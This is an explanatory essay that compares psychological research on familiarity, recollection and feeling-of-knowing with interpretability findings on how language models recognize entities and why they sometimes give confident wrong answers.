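# Familiarity Without Recollection: Human Memory as an Analogy for How Language Models Recognize Entities

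## What familiarity, recollection and entity recognition mean

In the psychology of memory, familiarity is the sense of having met something before, without recalling any details about it. Mandler (1980), in *Recognizing*, gave the example that psychologists still use. A passenger on a bus sees a man and feels sure of having seen him before, but cannot place him. At this point the man is only familiar. The passenger wonders whether he is someone from work, a film star or the milkman, and with luck remembers that he is the butcher from the supermarket.

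Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can end up in a seemingly similar position. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model named a famous paper that other people wrote. It declined to name one for a less well-known researcher. The model seems to have recognized Karpathy's name without retrieving a correct title, but unlike the passenger, it gave an answer anyway.

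AI researchers have started to use terms from memory research for cases like this. Whether those terms explain anything depends on distinctions that everyday English blurs.

### The vocabulary of memory research

"Recognition" is the most confusing term because its everyday meaning differs from Mandler's. In ordinary use, recognizing a man means knowing who he is. Mandler uses the word more narrowly, for the judgment that one has met a thing before, and he points out that memory experiments had rarely required people to say what the thing was. In the standard recognition test, people study a list of words or pictures, then see a mixture of studied and new items and sort the old from the new. Recall is more demanding. In free recall, as described in *Recognition Memory* (Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell, 2022), people have to produce the studied items without any external cue. A cue is the question,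 name or fragment from which retrieval starts.

A person can arrive at the verdict "old" in two ways. One is familiarity. The other is recollection, the retrieval of details of the earlier encounter, such as where or when it happened. *A Roadmap for Understanding Memory* adds a useful condition: the details were present during the original episode and are absent now, so the person has to supply them from memory. Familiarity supplies no such details and comes in degrees, like the strength of a signal. Mandler treats the two as separate and additive. If F is the probability that someone calls an item old because it is familiar, and R the probability that they do so through retrieval, then the probability of recognizing it is

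Rg = F + R − FR

If the probability of familiarity (F) is 0.5 and that of recollection (R) is 0.4, the probability of recognition is 0.7, because the 0.2 probability that both succeed is counted only once. Some researchers reject this two-process account and hold that recollection is just stronger memory.

The formula also shows why the man on the bus is a peculiar case, since recognition normally mixes both routes. Mandler himself calls familiarity on its own unusual in daily life and apparently absent from the laboratory. Tunney, Mullett and colleagues, in *Does the butcher-on-the-bus phenomenon require a dual-process explanation?*, call the example "a rhetorical device or hypothetical phenomenon". It illustrates the distinction between the two routes but isn't evidence for it.

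Mandler offers a reason why familiarity and retrieval should separate. He argues that repeated exposure binds together the parts of an item, such as the letters and sounds of a word or the features of a face, and that people experience this increasing cohesion as familiarity. Retrieval depends on links between the item and other things in memory. So someone who sees a name a hundred times without learning anything about its bearer should find it very familiar but have nothing to retrieve. If anything like this holds for a language model, the names to test for familiarity without retrieval are those that appear often in its training text with few facts attached.

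The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a further distinction in 1972, between episodic and semantic memory. Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, quote his definition of episodic memories as those for "personally experienced unique events". In his first version, semantic memory was organized knowledge of words, concepts and the relations between them; later versions widened it to knowledge of the world in general. On Tulving's account, semantic memory holds no record of how its contents were acquired. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France, but not when they learned it. The distinction is not sharp, and Tulving did not mean it to be. According to *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum*, he offered it as a "pretheoretical" first step, which later writers hardened into two cleanly separate kinds of memory.

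The butcher example involves both episodic and semantic memory. "Where have I seen him?" is an episodic question, and "What does he do for a living?" is a semantic one. Mandler calls the result of a successful search identification, and it includes both kinds of information: the person's name, what he does, and the contexts in which one usually meets him. Recollection in the strict sense covers only the episode. Familiarity also has a strict sense. Yonelinas and colleagues distinguish knowing that an animal is a dog, which makes it "familiar" in the everyday sense, from knowing that one has met this particular dog before. Recognition experiments measure only the second kind of familiarity.

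Nearly all questions that people ask a language model about a person are semantic, meaning they concern facts about the person rather than when the name first appeared in training. For this reason, the proposed model counterpart of recollection is attribute recall, which means producing a fact about an entity, such as a birthplace. The term "recollection" is best kept for humans. The analogy is therefore mismatched from the start, since much of the human evidence concerns memory for whether an item appeared on a list, while the model evidence concerns facts about people, films and cities.

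### How a transformer answers a factual question

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, networks that read text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and produce new text one token at a time. In the question "Where was Pietro Mennea born?", about the Italian sprinter, a tokenizer splits the name into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". This split comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, one of the two models in that study, has 28 layers.

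Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, each of which assigns a weight to every earlier position and copies over a weighted mixture of the information there. In these models, a token can't draw on anything that comes after it. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. Researchers often describe MLPs as a kind of lookup memory, in which particular input patterns retrieve particular stored content.

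Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Both add to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + MLP update

This running total at each position is the residual stream. The numbers a model computes along the way, in the residual stream and elsewhere, are its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position of the prompt into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen using these probabilities. To answer the question about Mennea, the model therefore has to move information from his name, in the middle of the prompt, to the final position.

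Geva and colleagues describe the solution in three steps. The first is enrichment, in which early layers, chiefly their MLPs, add information about the subject at the last token of the name. Here that token is "nea", the only one in the name that can draw on all the others. By the later layers, the vector at this position holds a lot of information about the subject. For the American footballer Joe Montana, the vocabulary items that match it best include "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the second step, information about the relation, here place of birth, moves to the final position of the prompt. In the third, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out the matching attribute from the enriched name and carry it to that final position, where the model can output "Barletta", or at least its first fragment.

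In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report a similar circuit in Gemma 2, a family of openly available models from Google. However, Geva and colleagues analysed only questions that their models answered correctly, and those models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, are old and small by today's standards. Their outline therefore describes successful recall, though it can suggest where recall might fail. The early layers may have no information about a birthplace to add, or they may add it and the later heads may fail to extract it, but these failures would look the same from the model's answers alone.

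### Entity recognition and how to measure it

Researchers also look for a model's counterpart of familiarity at the last token of the name. Ferrando and colleagues call this counterpart entity recognition, and define it as the model's detection of whether it can recall facts about an entity. (This is unrelated to named entity recognition, the older text-processing task of finding the names in a document.) An entity-familiarity signal is a pattern in the activations that reliably separates known from unknown entities.

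Ferrando and colleagues classify an entity as "known" if the model gets at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it gets all of them wrong, and they discard the rest. They acknowledge that this mislabels some entities, since a model may guess an attribute correctly or fail on the particular ones they chose. The definition also makes "known" closer to recall than to familiarity. A person can find a face familiar just from having met someone before, whereas a model must be able to produce facts about an entity for it to count as known. A name that appeared thousands of times in training would still be classified as unknown if the model got everything about it wrong.

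Other studies use "recognition" to describe what a model writes, and they too define it in different ways. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a model recognizes a public figure if its answer indicates that it knows the person, and a separate recall score measures whether its facts agree with the database Wikidata. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) counts a person as recognized only if the answer demonstrates genuine memory of them, so a fluent invention scores zero. An answer that indicates knowledge of someone but gets every fact wrong would count as recognition under the first definition but not the second. Because the second definition requires recall, it can't be used to test whether recognition can occur without recall.

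The model studies repeatedly use probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as "known entity", from a model's activations. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve also addresses a problem in memory research. In a made-up example from Yonelinas and colleagues, people in one condition correctly call 78% of the old pictures old, but also call 35% of the new ones old. In another condition, the figures are 60% and 10%. It is unclear from these figures which condition has the better memory, because people in the first may just be more willing to say "old". Researchers can vary that willingness and plot the rate of correct "old" responses against the rate of false ones at each setting, which produces the curve. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive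 case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A high AUROC means that a probe's scores separate known from unknown names well, and the measure doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold.

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret on its own. A sparse autoencoder addresses this problem. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary's entries are called latents, and many of them respond to something a person can name. Lindsey and colleagues use related units, which they call features.

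The last tool is steering. Researchers choose a direction d, such as that of a latent, and add it to the residual stream with some strength α while the model runs, so that x becomes x + αd. They then see how the output changes. If adding d changes the answers, the model's behaviour depends on d in at least some way. A probe can't show this, because it may find information in the activations that the model never uses.

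### Four claims

The familiarity analogy is usually presented as a single idea, but it contains at least four claims. One can accept some of them and reject others, and none requires brains and transformers to work alike. *Before the Word* (2026) compares naming failures in small models with the human tip-of-the-tongue state, but it limits the comparison to a pattern of outcomes and disclaims any shared mechanism. It makes sense to limit the familiarity analogy in the same way.

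Claim A is that recognition can occur without attribute recall. A person may find a face or name familiar without recalling facts about its bearer, and a language model's activations may mark a name as known while the model gets the person's birthplace wrong. Such cases don't establish that recognition and recall are separate processes, because differences in overall memory strength could explain them. If recognition needs only a little strength and recall needs a lot, a moderately strong memory would produce recognition without recall. To show that two processes are at work, researchers need cases that a single strength cannot produce, such as a manipulation that lowers one and leaves the other unchanged.

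Claim B is that recognition influences whether the system answers at all. This is a causal claim, so correlations alone cannot settle it. Mandler describes a similar idea in a 1971 model of human memory, in which people say "old" at once if an item's familiarity is above a high threshold, say "new" at once if it is below a low one, and search their memory only in between. Familiarity determines whether they answer at once or search, though it contains none of the details. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that something comparable happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining is the default and features that represent known entities suppress it. Claim B applies only to models that have learned to abstain, that is, to decline for lack of knowledge. Initial training on predicting text does little to encourage abstaining, because it rewards a plausible continuation whether or not the model has learned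 the answer.

The analogy is of practical interest because of claim C, that strong recognition combined with failed recall produces confident wrong answers. Psychologists call a false answer confabulation when the speaker neither means to deceive nor knows that it is false. Applied to a model, the word can only mean a fluent invention stated without hedging, and it implies nothing about awareness. C does not follow from A and B. The passenger on the bus recognizes the man without recalling who he is, but he doesn't invent an occupation for him. He keeps trying to remember, or admits that he can't place him. The butcher example therefore lends C very little support, and the evidence that C holds for humans has to come from elsewhere. For models, we also have to rule out the possibility that they guess whether or not a name is familiar. If C is right, then among names about which a model lacks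 the requested fact, it should invent answers more often for the familiar ones.

The last claim, D, is that some failures are failures of access rather than storage. In Renoult and Rugg's account, Tulving held that a person retrieves a stored memory only with a suitable cue, so someone who cannot answer one question may succeed with another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) proposes that a language model can likewise encode a fact that a question fails to bring out. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one favourable context, whether or not the model can answer questions about it. The paper compares this with the tip-of-the-tongue state and with the feeling of knowing, in which people who cannot recall an answer predict that they would recognize it, but it does not claim that models have human-like cognitive processes. D is independent of the other three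 claims. A model could confidently misattribute a paper to Karpathy because it never stored a correct title, or because it stored several and the question retrieved none of them. A better question, or more time to work on it, would help only in the second case.

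## Laboratory experiments on whether familiarity and recollection are separate

A person who recognizes a word from a study list says "yes" whether the word brought back details or only seemed familiar. To find out whether two processes produce that answer, psychologists need a way to divide the "yes" responses between them. The three main methods they have developed all rely on assumptions about how the two processes combine to estimate how much each contributes, and most of the arguments in this field concern those assumptions.

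### Remember/know judgments

In 1985 Tulving proposed asking people how they recognize words from a list. They write R ("remember") next to a word if recognizing it brings back something about its appearance in the list, and K ("know") if they recognize it on some other basis. Gardiner (1988), in *Functional aspects of recollective experience*, explained the difference to his participants with two questions. You know your own name without thinking of any particular event when someone asks for it, but if they ask which film you saw last, you usually remember something about seeing it.

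Gardiner gave 32 students 36 words each. Half the students wrote down a rhyme for each word, and half wrote down a word related in meaning. An hour later they had to find the 36 words among 36 new ones. The students who had thought about meaning recognized more words, but only because they gave more "remember" responses. "Know" responses were about equally common in both groups. In each group, 14 of the 16 students gave more "know" responses to old words than to new ones, and the other two gave equal numbers, so these responses weren't blind guesses. Gardiner argued that "know" can't just mean a weak memory, because better study should help weak memories too.

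Getting from these responses to estimates takes an assumption. The rate of "remember" responses to old words serves as the estimate of recollection, R. The rate of "know" responses, K, is a poor estimate of familiarity, F, because people may answer "know" only when they recollect nothing. A word that is both familiar and recollected goes down as "remember". If the two processes are independent, as in Mandler's formula, then

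K = F(1 − R), so F = K / (1 − R)

Gardiner and Parkin (1990) discuss two alternatives in *Attention and recollective experience in recognition memory*. Familiarity and recollection might be exclusive, so that no word is both familiar and recollected, or redundant, so that every recollected word is also familiar.

The choice makes a large difference to an experiment that Yonelinas (2001), in *Consciousness, Control, and Confidence*, ran with 18 students. The students read words aloud, and for half of the words they also had to judge whether one number lay between two others. This distraction cut "remember" responses from 0.45 to 0.29 and raised "know" responses from 0.38 to 0.45. Applying each assumption to these averages gives three different pictures of familiarity:

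| Assumed relation | Familiarity | Full attention | Divided attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | K | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Independent | K / (1 − R) | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Redundant | K + R | 0.83 | 0.74 |

So the same responses can mean that distraction strengthened familiarity or that it weakened it. Gardiner and Parkin favoured exclusivity. In their experiment, 54 people studied 36 words each, some of them while calling out the pitch of tones that came at one of two speeds. "Remember" responses fell with each increase in distraction, while "know" responses stayed level. If the processes were independent and distraction didn't affect familiarity, "know" responses should have risen, because some words that people no longer recollected would still have felt familiar. Yonelinas keeps the independence assumption and concludes from results like these that distraction must have reduced familiarity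 too, and remember/know data alone can't show which assumption is right.

The method also depends on people understanding the instructions. Some take "remember" to mean "I'm sure", so they sometimes answer "remember" to words that were never on the list. In Yonelinas's experiments, about 2% of responses to new words were "remember".

### Process dissociation

Larry Jacoby's method, from 1991, doesn't rely on reports of experience. It uses a pair of tests in which recollection helps people to say "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Suppose people hear one list of words and then see another list on a screen. In the inclusion test they say "yes" to any word from either list. They will accept a heard word if they recollect it or, failing that, if it is familiar:

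inclusion = R + F(1 − R)

In the exclusion test they say "yes" only to words from the screen, and must reject any word that they recollect hearing. If a word is familiar but they can't tell which list it came from, the instructions tell them to say "yes". They will therefore wrongly accept a heard word only if it is familiar and they don't recollect it:

exclusion = F(1 − R)

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves R. If people accept 72% of the heard words in the inclusion test and 32% in the exclusion test, then R = 0.72 − 0.32 = 0.40. Familiarity is F = 0.32 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.53. The estimate depends on the mistakes in the exclusion test because they show how often familiarity operates without recollection.

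Independence is again an assumption. The equations also require R and F to be the same in both tests, and people to be equally willing to say "yes" in both. That last condition failed when Yonelinas used the method, as his participants accepted 19% of new words in the inclusion test but only 11% in the exclusion test. For words whose pleasantness they had rated, simple subtraction gives an R of 0.63 (0.77 − 0.14). After correcting for the difference in willingness, he estimated R at 0.57.

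Another problem is that the experimenter decides what counts as recollection. Someone may recollect coughing when a word was presented, but not whether they heard the word or saw it. Under the exclusion instructions they will probably say "yes", and the equations attribute that answer to familiarity, which inflates its estimate. Parks discusses this as noncriterial recollection, meaning recollection of details that don't help with the task. The problem gets worse when the two lists are alike, because fewer of the details people recollect distinguish them.

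### The receiver operating characteristic model

The third method uses confidence ratings to draw a receiver operating characteristic curve. People rate each word from 1 (sure it is new) to 6 (sure it is old). The first point on the curve plots the hit rate (the share of old words accepted) against the false alarm rate (the share of new words accepted) when only 6s count as "yes". Counting both 5s and 6s as "yes" gives the next point, and so on down the scale.

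Yonelinas proposed in 1994 that recollection and familiarity leave different marks on the shape of this curve. In his model familiarity is graded. New words vary in familiarity around one average and old words around a higher one, with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. People accept any word whose familiarity exceeds a cut-off, c. Recollection is a threshold process: with probability R an old word brings back accurate details, and otherwise it brings back none. The model's equations are

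P("yes" to an old word) = R + (1 − R) Φ(d′/2 − c)

P("yes" to a new word) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A computer finds the values of R and d′ that bring the curve closest to the observed points. For words read with full attention in the distraction experiment, these were R = 0.49 and d′ = 1.10. With a strict cut-off of c = 1, the equations then predict 66% hits and 6% false alarms. Relaxing the cut-off to c = 0 gives 85% and 29%. The students' actual rates at two of their confidence levels were 65% and 5%, and 84% and 28%.

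If people used only familiarity, the curve would be symmetrical about the diagonal that runs from the top left corner to the bottom right. Recollection adds hits without adding false alarms, even at the strictest cut-off, so it pushes up the left end of the curve. Psychologists measure the asymmetry by converting both rates to z-scores, which turns the curve into a roughly straight line. A symmetrical curve gives a line with a slope of 1. The slopes in this experiment were 0.63 with full attention and 0.75 with divided attention. After Yonelinas removed the contribution of words that students said they remembered, the slopes were 0.99 and 1.08, close to the slope of 1 that the model predicts for familiarity alone.

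According to the threshold account, people can recollect more or less about a word once it passes the threshold, but below it they retrieve nothing accurate, so relaxing the cut-off can't produce more recollection. Yonelinas found that 94% of "remember" responses came with the highest confidence rating, 6. This supports the account less strongly than it may seem, because people who used "remember" merely for their strongest memories would also rate them 6.

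### What affects one process more than the other

*The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, 2002) reviewed thirty years of research on dissociations, which are results where a manipulation changes one process more than the other. In one of the simplest, people who have to answer very quickly get worse at judging which things went together at study, while their judgments of whether they saw a single item suffer less. Yonelinas and colleagues describe a wider pattern in which hurrying or distracting people during the test lowers estimates of recollection and leaves familiarity relatively unaffected. This fits the idea that familiarity is fast and fairly automatic, while recollection requires a slower search.

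Distraction during study reduces recollection more than familiarity. In Yonelinas's 2001 experiment, it lowered recollection (R) from 0.49 to 0.31 and familiarity (d′) from 1.10 to 0.92. Across that experiment and three variations on it, recollection fell by 37% on average and familiarity by 10%.

Depth of processing, or how far people think about a word's meaning, shows a similar imbalance. In another of his experiments, people heard words and either rated their pleasantness (deep processing) or counted their syllables (shallow processing). Separate groups of 18 took each of the three kinds of test:

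| Method | Recollection: deep | Recollection: shallow | Familiarity: deep | Familiarity: shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember/know | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Process dissociation | 0.57 | 0.25 | d′ = 0.79 | d′ = 0.50 |
| Confidence curve | 0.50 | 0.24 | d′ = 0.94 | d′ = 0.60 |

(The remember/know figures for familiarity are probabilities, calculated from the average responses as K / (1 − R), so they aren't on the same scale as d′.)

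Yonelinas takes the agreement between the three methods as evidence that they measure the same two processes. The agreement is good evidence that introspective reports track something that objective tests also detect. But it can't confirm that the processes are independent, because all three calculations assume independence. If that assumption is wrong, all three methods may well be wrong.

A change at study could affect recollection more than familiarity even if both scores reflected a single quantity, because the recollection score could be more sensitive to it. Effects that are larger for familiarity are therefore more informative. Yonelinas and colleagues report that flashing a word just before it appears in the test, too briefly for people to notice, makes them more likely to find it familiar but generally doesn't affect recollection. Familiarity also fades faster than recollection over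 short delays.

### One scale with two cut-offs

Donaldson (1996), in *The role of decision processes in remembering and knowing*, argued that remember/know results don't require two kinds of memory. On his account, every word in the test has some memory strength, and people set two cut-offs. They say "yes" to any word above the lower cut-off and "remember" to any word above the higher one. They say "know" to words that fall between the two.

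A single memory strength need not make "remember" and "know" responses rise and fall together, as Gardiner assumed it would, because "know" covers the middle of the strength scale. When words are studied less well, some move from "remember" to "know" and others move from "know" to "no". If equal numbers move each way, the rate of "know" responses stays the same.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the cut-offs. Let the strength of well-studied words average 2 and that of poorly studied words average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Moving the pair of cut-offs along the scale gives these response rates:

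| Cut-offs for "yes" and "remember" | "Remember": well studied | "Remember": poorly studied | "Know": well studied | "Know": poorly studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 16% | 2% | 34% | 14% |
| 1 and 2 | 50% | 16% | 34% | 34% |
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 50% | 14% | 34% |

The memories are the same in every row, but better study increases "know" responses in the top row, has no effect on them in the middle row and reduces them in the bottom row.

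Donaldson found all of these patterns in published work. Two of the experiments compared words people produced themselves with words they only read. In a 1992 experiment by Wippich, producing the words raised both "remember" responses (0.40 against 0.17) and "know" responses (0.31 against 0.24). In Gardiner's second experiment, where people were given a first letter and produced words such as opposites, doing so raised "remember" responses (0.42 against 0.26) but hardly changed "know" responses (0.18 against 0.20). In Tulving's original study, people gave fewer "remember" responses but more "know" responses after eight days than after one.

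Donaldson also tested two predictions on 80 conditions from 28 experiments. The first was that if "remember" is only a stricter "yes", a measure of memory that corrects for the cut-off should be the same for "remember" responses as for all "yes" responses. The averages were close, at 0.83 for "remember" responses and 0.86 for all "yes" responses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. However, the figure for all "yes" responses was higher in 60 of the 80 conditions, which Donaldson attributed to possible flaws in the measure. The second prediction was that "know" responses should discriminate old from new words better when people are more cautious about saying "yes", and they did, with a correlation of 0.57.

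Yonelinas's equations also imply that correlation, so it favours Donaldson's account less than it seems to. With R = 0.49 and d′ = 1.10 again, and a strict cut-off (c = 1), the equations predict that people will say "know" to 17% of old words and 6% of new ones. With a lax cut-off (c = −1), they predict 48% and 67%, so new words are now more likely than old ones to get a "know" response. This happens because nearly half of the old words have already been given a "remember" response and can't get a "know" response.

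The objection has lasted. John Dunn argued in *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments* (2004) that a single scale with two cut-offs is fully compatible with the findings critics had brought against it. In *The remember response* (2005), Rotello, Macmillan and colleagues concluded that "remember" responses are graded, shift with people's bias and don't measure recollection alone. This undermines the simplest use of the method, in which the rate of "remember" responses is taken as the rate of recollection.

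### Replies and a compromise

The main reply to Donaldson uses the shape of the confidence curve, because moving a cut-off only moves a point along the curve. Yonelinas and colleagues point out that showing words for longer, or more often, raises the curve without changing its asymmetry, while getting people to think about the words' meaning raises it and makes it more asymmetrical. A model that represents memory with a single number can't produce both results.

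However, a single-scale model can also produce asymmetrical curves without any recollection if it has a second parameter. In this unequal-variance model, old words are stronger than new ones on average and their strength varies more, perhaps because people study some words more carefully than others. Its curves can look almost identical to those of the two-process model on ordinary recognition tests.

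The models come apart when familiarity is of no use. Suppose people study pairs of words and then have to tell the original pairs from rearranged ones. Every word in the test is old, so familiarity can't help much. Setting d′ to 0 in Yonelinas's equations gives

hits = R + (1 − R) × false alarms

which is a straight line. The unequal-variance model predicts a curve. Yonelinas and colleagues report straight lines in tests of this kind, and in tests that ask where a word appeared or who spoke it. They also cite several experiments that deliberately made study more uneven and found no sign that this explains the wider spread of old words. Both results count against the unequal-variance model. They are less decisive against one strength in general, since their authors grant that their own model is too simple and that researchers haven't yet compared the newer alternatives across enough kinds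 of test.

In 2010 John Wixted and Laura Mickes proposed a compromise in *A continuous dual-process model of remember/know judgments*. They accept that recollection and familiarity are different processes, but treat both as graded. In their model, people add the two signals and use the total to decide whether a word is old and how sure they are. A strong total can come mostly from recollection or mostly from familiarity, so the model allows for cases like Mandler's passenger on the bus. Wixted and Mickes still agree with Donaldson that remember/know judgments, as researchers normally collect them, mainly separate strong memories from weak ones.

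On this view, one can reject the threshold and most uses of the remember/know method without rejecting the distinction between recollection and familiarity. Yonelinas already allows recollections to vary in richness, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether they fade gradually or fail altogether below some point.

### Evidence from brain damage

If familiarity and recollection depend on different parts of the brain, damage should be able to remove one and spare the other. The regions thought to support them are in the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe. Yonelinas (2025) argues in *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe* that recollection depends critically on the hippocampus, and familiarity on nearby regions such as the perirhinal cortex.

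Researchers have described patients who lost recollection but kept much of their familiarity, often after damage to the hippocampus. Some patients with amnesia also produce symmetrical confidence curves, as expected if they rely on familiarity alone. But a single memory strength could also explain the loss of recollection. If damage weakens every memory, the memories above the higher cut-off will drop below it, and "remember" responses will become rare while many words still pass the lower cut-off. Weaker memory could also explain the symmetrical curves, since healthy students produced a more symmetrical curve for words they studied while distracted.

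The reverse pattern is harder to explain this way, and much rarer. *The amygdala is not necessary for the familiarity aspect of recognition memory* notes that few patients seem to have a selective loss of familiarity. The best known is NB, whom Bowles and colleagues described in 2007. To treat her epilepsy, surgeons had removed parts of her medial temporal lobe, including perirhinal cortex, but spared the hippocampus. Her familiarity was impaired but her recollection was intact, whereas a weaker memory overall would have reduced both. The impairment appeared in her confidence curves and in tests with response deadlines, as well as in her low rate of "know" responses, which makes it less likely that she was just cautious about saying "yes". *Hemispheric Lateralization Interrupted* compares her with patients who had the standard operation for the same kind of epilepsy, and whose recollection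 was impaired while their familiarity was intact.

In *The role of the human hippocampus in familiarity-based and recollection-based recognition memory*, Wixted and Squire (2010) dispute the anatomical part of this account, arguing that the hippocampus supports both familiarity and recollection. They object that groups of patients with hippocampal damage do badly on simple recognition as well as on recall. They also object that studies linking the hippocampus to recollection have usually compared strong memories with weak ones, so the difference they found may be one of memory strength.

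A later patient, MH, provides some support for both sides. MH had damage to the perirhinal cortex that appeared to spare the hippocampus and, like NB, had impaired familiarity and preserved recollection. *Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory* found that MH did worse on familiarity and better on recollection than patients with hippocampal damage. But those patients also had poorer familiarity than healthy people, as Squire and Wixted would expect. Across patients, a smaller hippocampus was associated with poorer recollection. Poorer familiarity was associated with a smaller parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring region, but not with a smaller perirhinal cortex. This makes it harder to assign each process to a single region, because NB's familiarity was impaired even though her surgeons had left her parahippocampal cortex in place.

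Where each process happens is a separate question from how many processes there are. Two processes could share the hippocampus, and Wixted's own model with Mickes contains two. NB and MH are relevant to the number of processes because they lost the kind of memory that other patients kept.

### What would show two processes

The dispute suggests a fairly exact standard for judging whether familiarity and recollection are separate. Suppose a recognition score and a score for retrieving details both rise with a single underlying strength. They may rise at very different rates, so a manipulation may change one a lot and the other hardly at all. But the conditions must rank in the same order on both scores. If people recognize the items in condition A better than those in condition B, they can't retrieve more details in B.

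If people recognized one set of items better but retrieved more about another, that reversal would be evidence for two processes. Mandler's theory suggests a way to produce it. People could see one set of names many times with no information attached, and another set once, each with a memorable story. If they recognized the repeated names better but retrieved more about the others, a single memory strength couldn't explain the result. Showing that a language model's familiarity signal is separate from its attribute recall would require the same kind of reversal.

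This works only if the scores meet certain conditions. "Know" responses don't qualify, because they can go up or down as strength increases. A single "yes" rate doesn't qualify either, because it mixes memory with willingness to say "yes". Estimates of familiarity that involve dividing by 1 − R carry over any error in R. The standard approach is to pick manipulations that should mainly affect one process and see which estimate changes. Pratte and Rouder (2012) warn that even this approach has statistical difficulties that earlier work overlooked.

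A reversal would also show only that more than one quantity is involved. The unequal-variance model has two, and neither is recollection. To identify the quantities, researchers must predict which manipulation or injury should affect which score, and in which direction. The comparison between MH and the hippocampal patients comes closest to this, since it shows a reversal in the direction expected from the earlier case of NB. But it depends on one rare patient and on the methods used to estimate familiarity.

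## Experiments on feeling-of-knowing and tip-of-the-tongue states

Someone who sees a familiar man on a bus but can't say who he is may still feel sure of recognizing the answer if someone else gave it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. It is probably the closest human parallel to a language model that marks a name as known but can't report anything correct about the entity. How close the parallel is depends on what triggers the feeling, which psychologists have disagreed about since the 1960s.

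### Hart's procedure

Most later studies use some version of J. T. Hart's three-step procedure. People first try to answer a question from memory, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. Those who fail judge whether they would recognize the answer. They then take a multiple-choice test. In an example from Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), the choices are Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

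Hart (1965) reported two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. Both groups could predict to some extent which answers they would recognize, and Hart called the feeling a "relatively accurate indicator of memory storage". Koriat (1995) notes that many later studies replicated the result. People's predictions are usually better than chance but far from perfect.

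Hart's explanation was that people have a monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory without retrieving it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which you can check to see whether a file exists without opening the file. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned.

But accurate predictions don't require a monitor. People often predict things from indirect evidence, and someone who has read a lot of astronomy can reasonably expect to recognize the name of a planet. Koriat also objects to how researchers usually collect the judgments. Suppose they ask for the name of the tiny principality between France and Spain. Someone who answers "Andorra" goes on to the next question, while someone who answers "Liechtenstein" has to rate a feeling of knowing, and can tell from being asked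 that the answer was wrong. Researchers also treat the rating as a judgment about Andorra, although the person may have been thinking only of Liechtenstein.

### Familiarity with the question

Another possibility is that people expect to know an answer because the words of the question are familiar, not because of anything they remember about the answer. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tested this idea with arithmetic problems, some of which they repeated many times. People had to decide very quickly whether they could retrieve the answer or would have to work it out.

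Repeating a problem teaches people its answer and also makes the problem more familiar. To separate the two, Reder and Ritter included new problems made from old parts. People who had already seen 25 + 39 were more likely to think they knew 25 × 39, although learning that the sum is 64 doesn't help them retrieve the product, 975. Their judgments depended on how often they had seen the parts of the problem, not on whether they had the answer. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, describe a later experiment in which repeated exposure made people more likely to think they knew the answers, even when they hadn't had enough time to find them.

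In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, published the same year, Schwartz and Metcalfe used word pairs to separate the influence of the cue from that of the answer. People either read the second word of each pair or generated it themselves, and the first word later served as the cue. They had also rated half of the cues for pleasantness. Generating the second word improved recall but didn't affect feelings of knowing, while rating the cue strengthened feelings of knowing but didn't affect recall.

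People should recall more of the words they generated for unrated cues, but have stronger feelings of knowing about words they only read for cues they had rated. A single memory strength doesn't seem able to produce this reversal. However, people judged only the words they failed to recall. Generating words helps people recall the easiest ones, which removes those words from the judgments and could hide an effect on the rest. In another experiment by the same researchers, which used general-knowledge questions, showing people either the cue or the answer after their first attempt at recall strengthened the feeling of knowing.

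### What comes to mind during the search

Koriat proposes that people base the feeling of knowing on what comes to mind while they search their memory. Even a failed search usually brings up something, such as a first letter, a related fact or a similar name. The feeling is stronger when more of these fragments come to mind and when they come more easily. Koriat argues that people can't directly tell whether the fragments are correct, so wrong ones should strengthen the feeling too.

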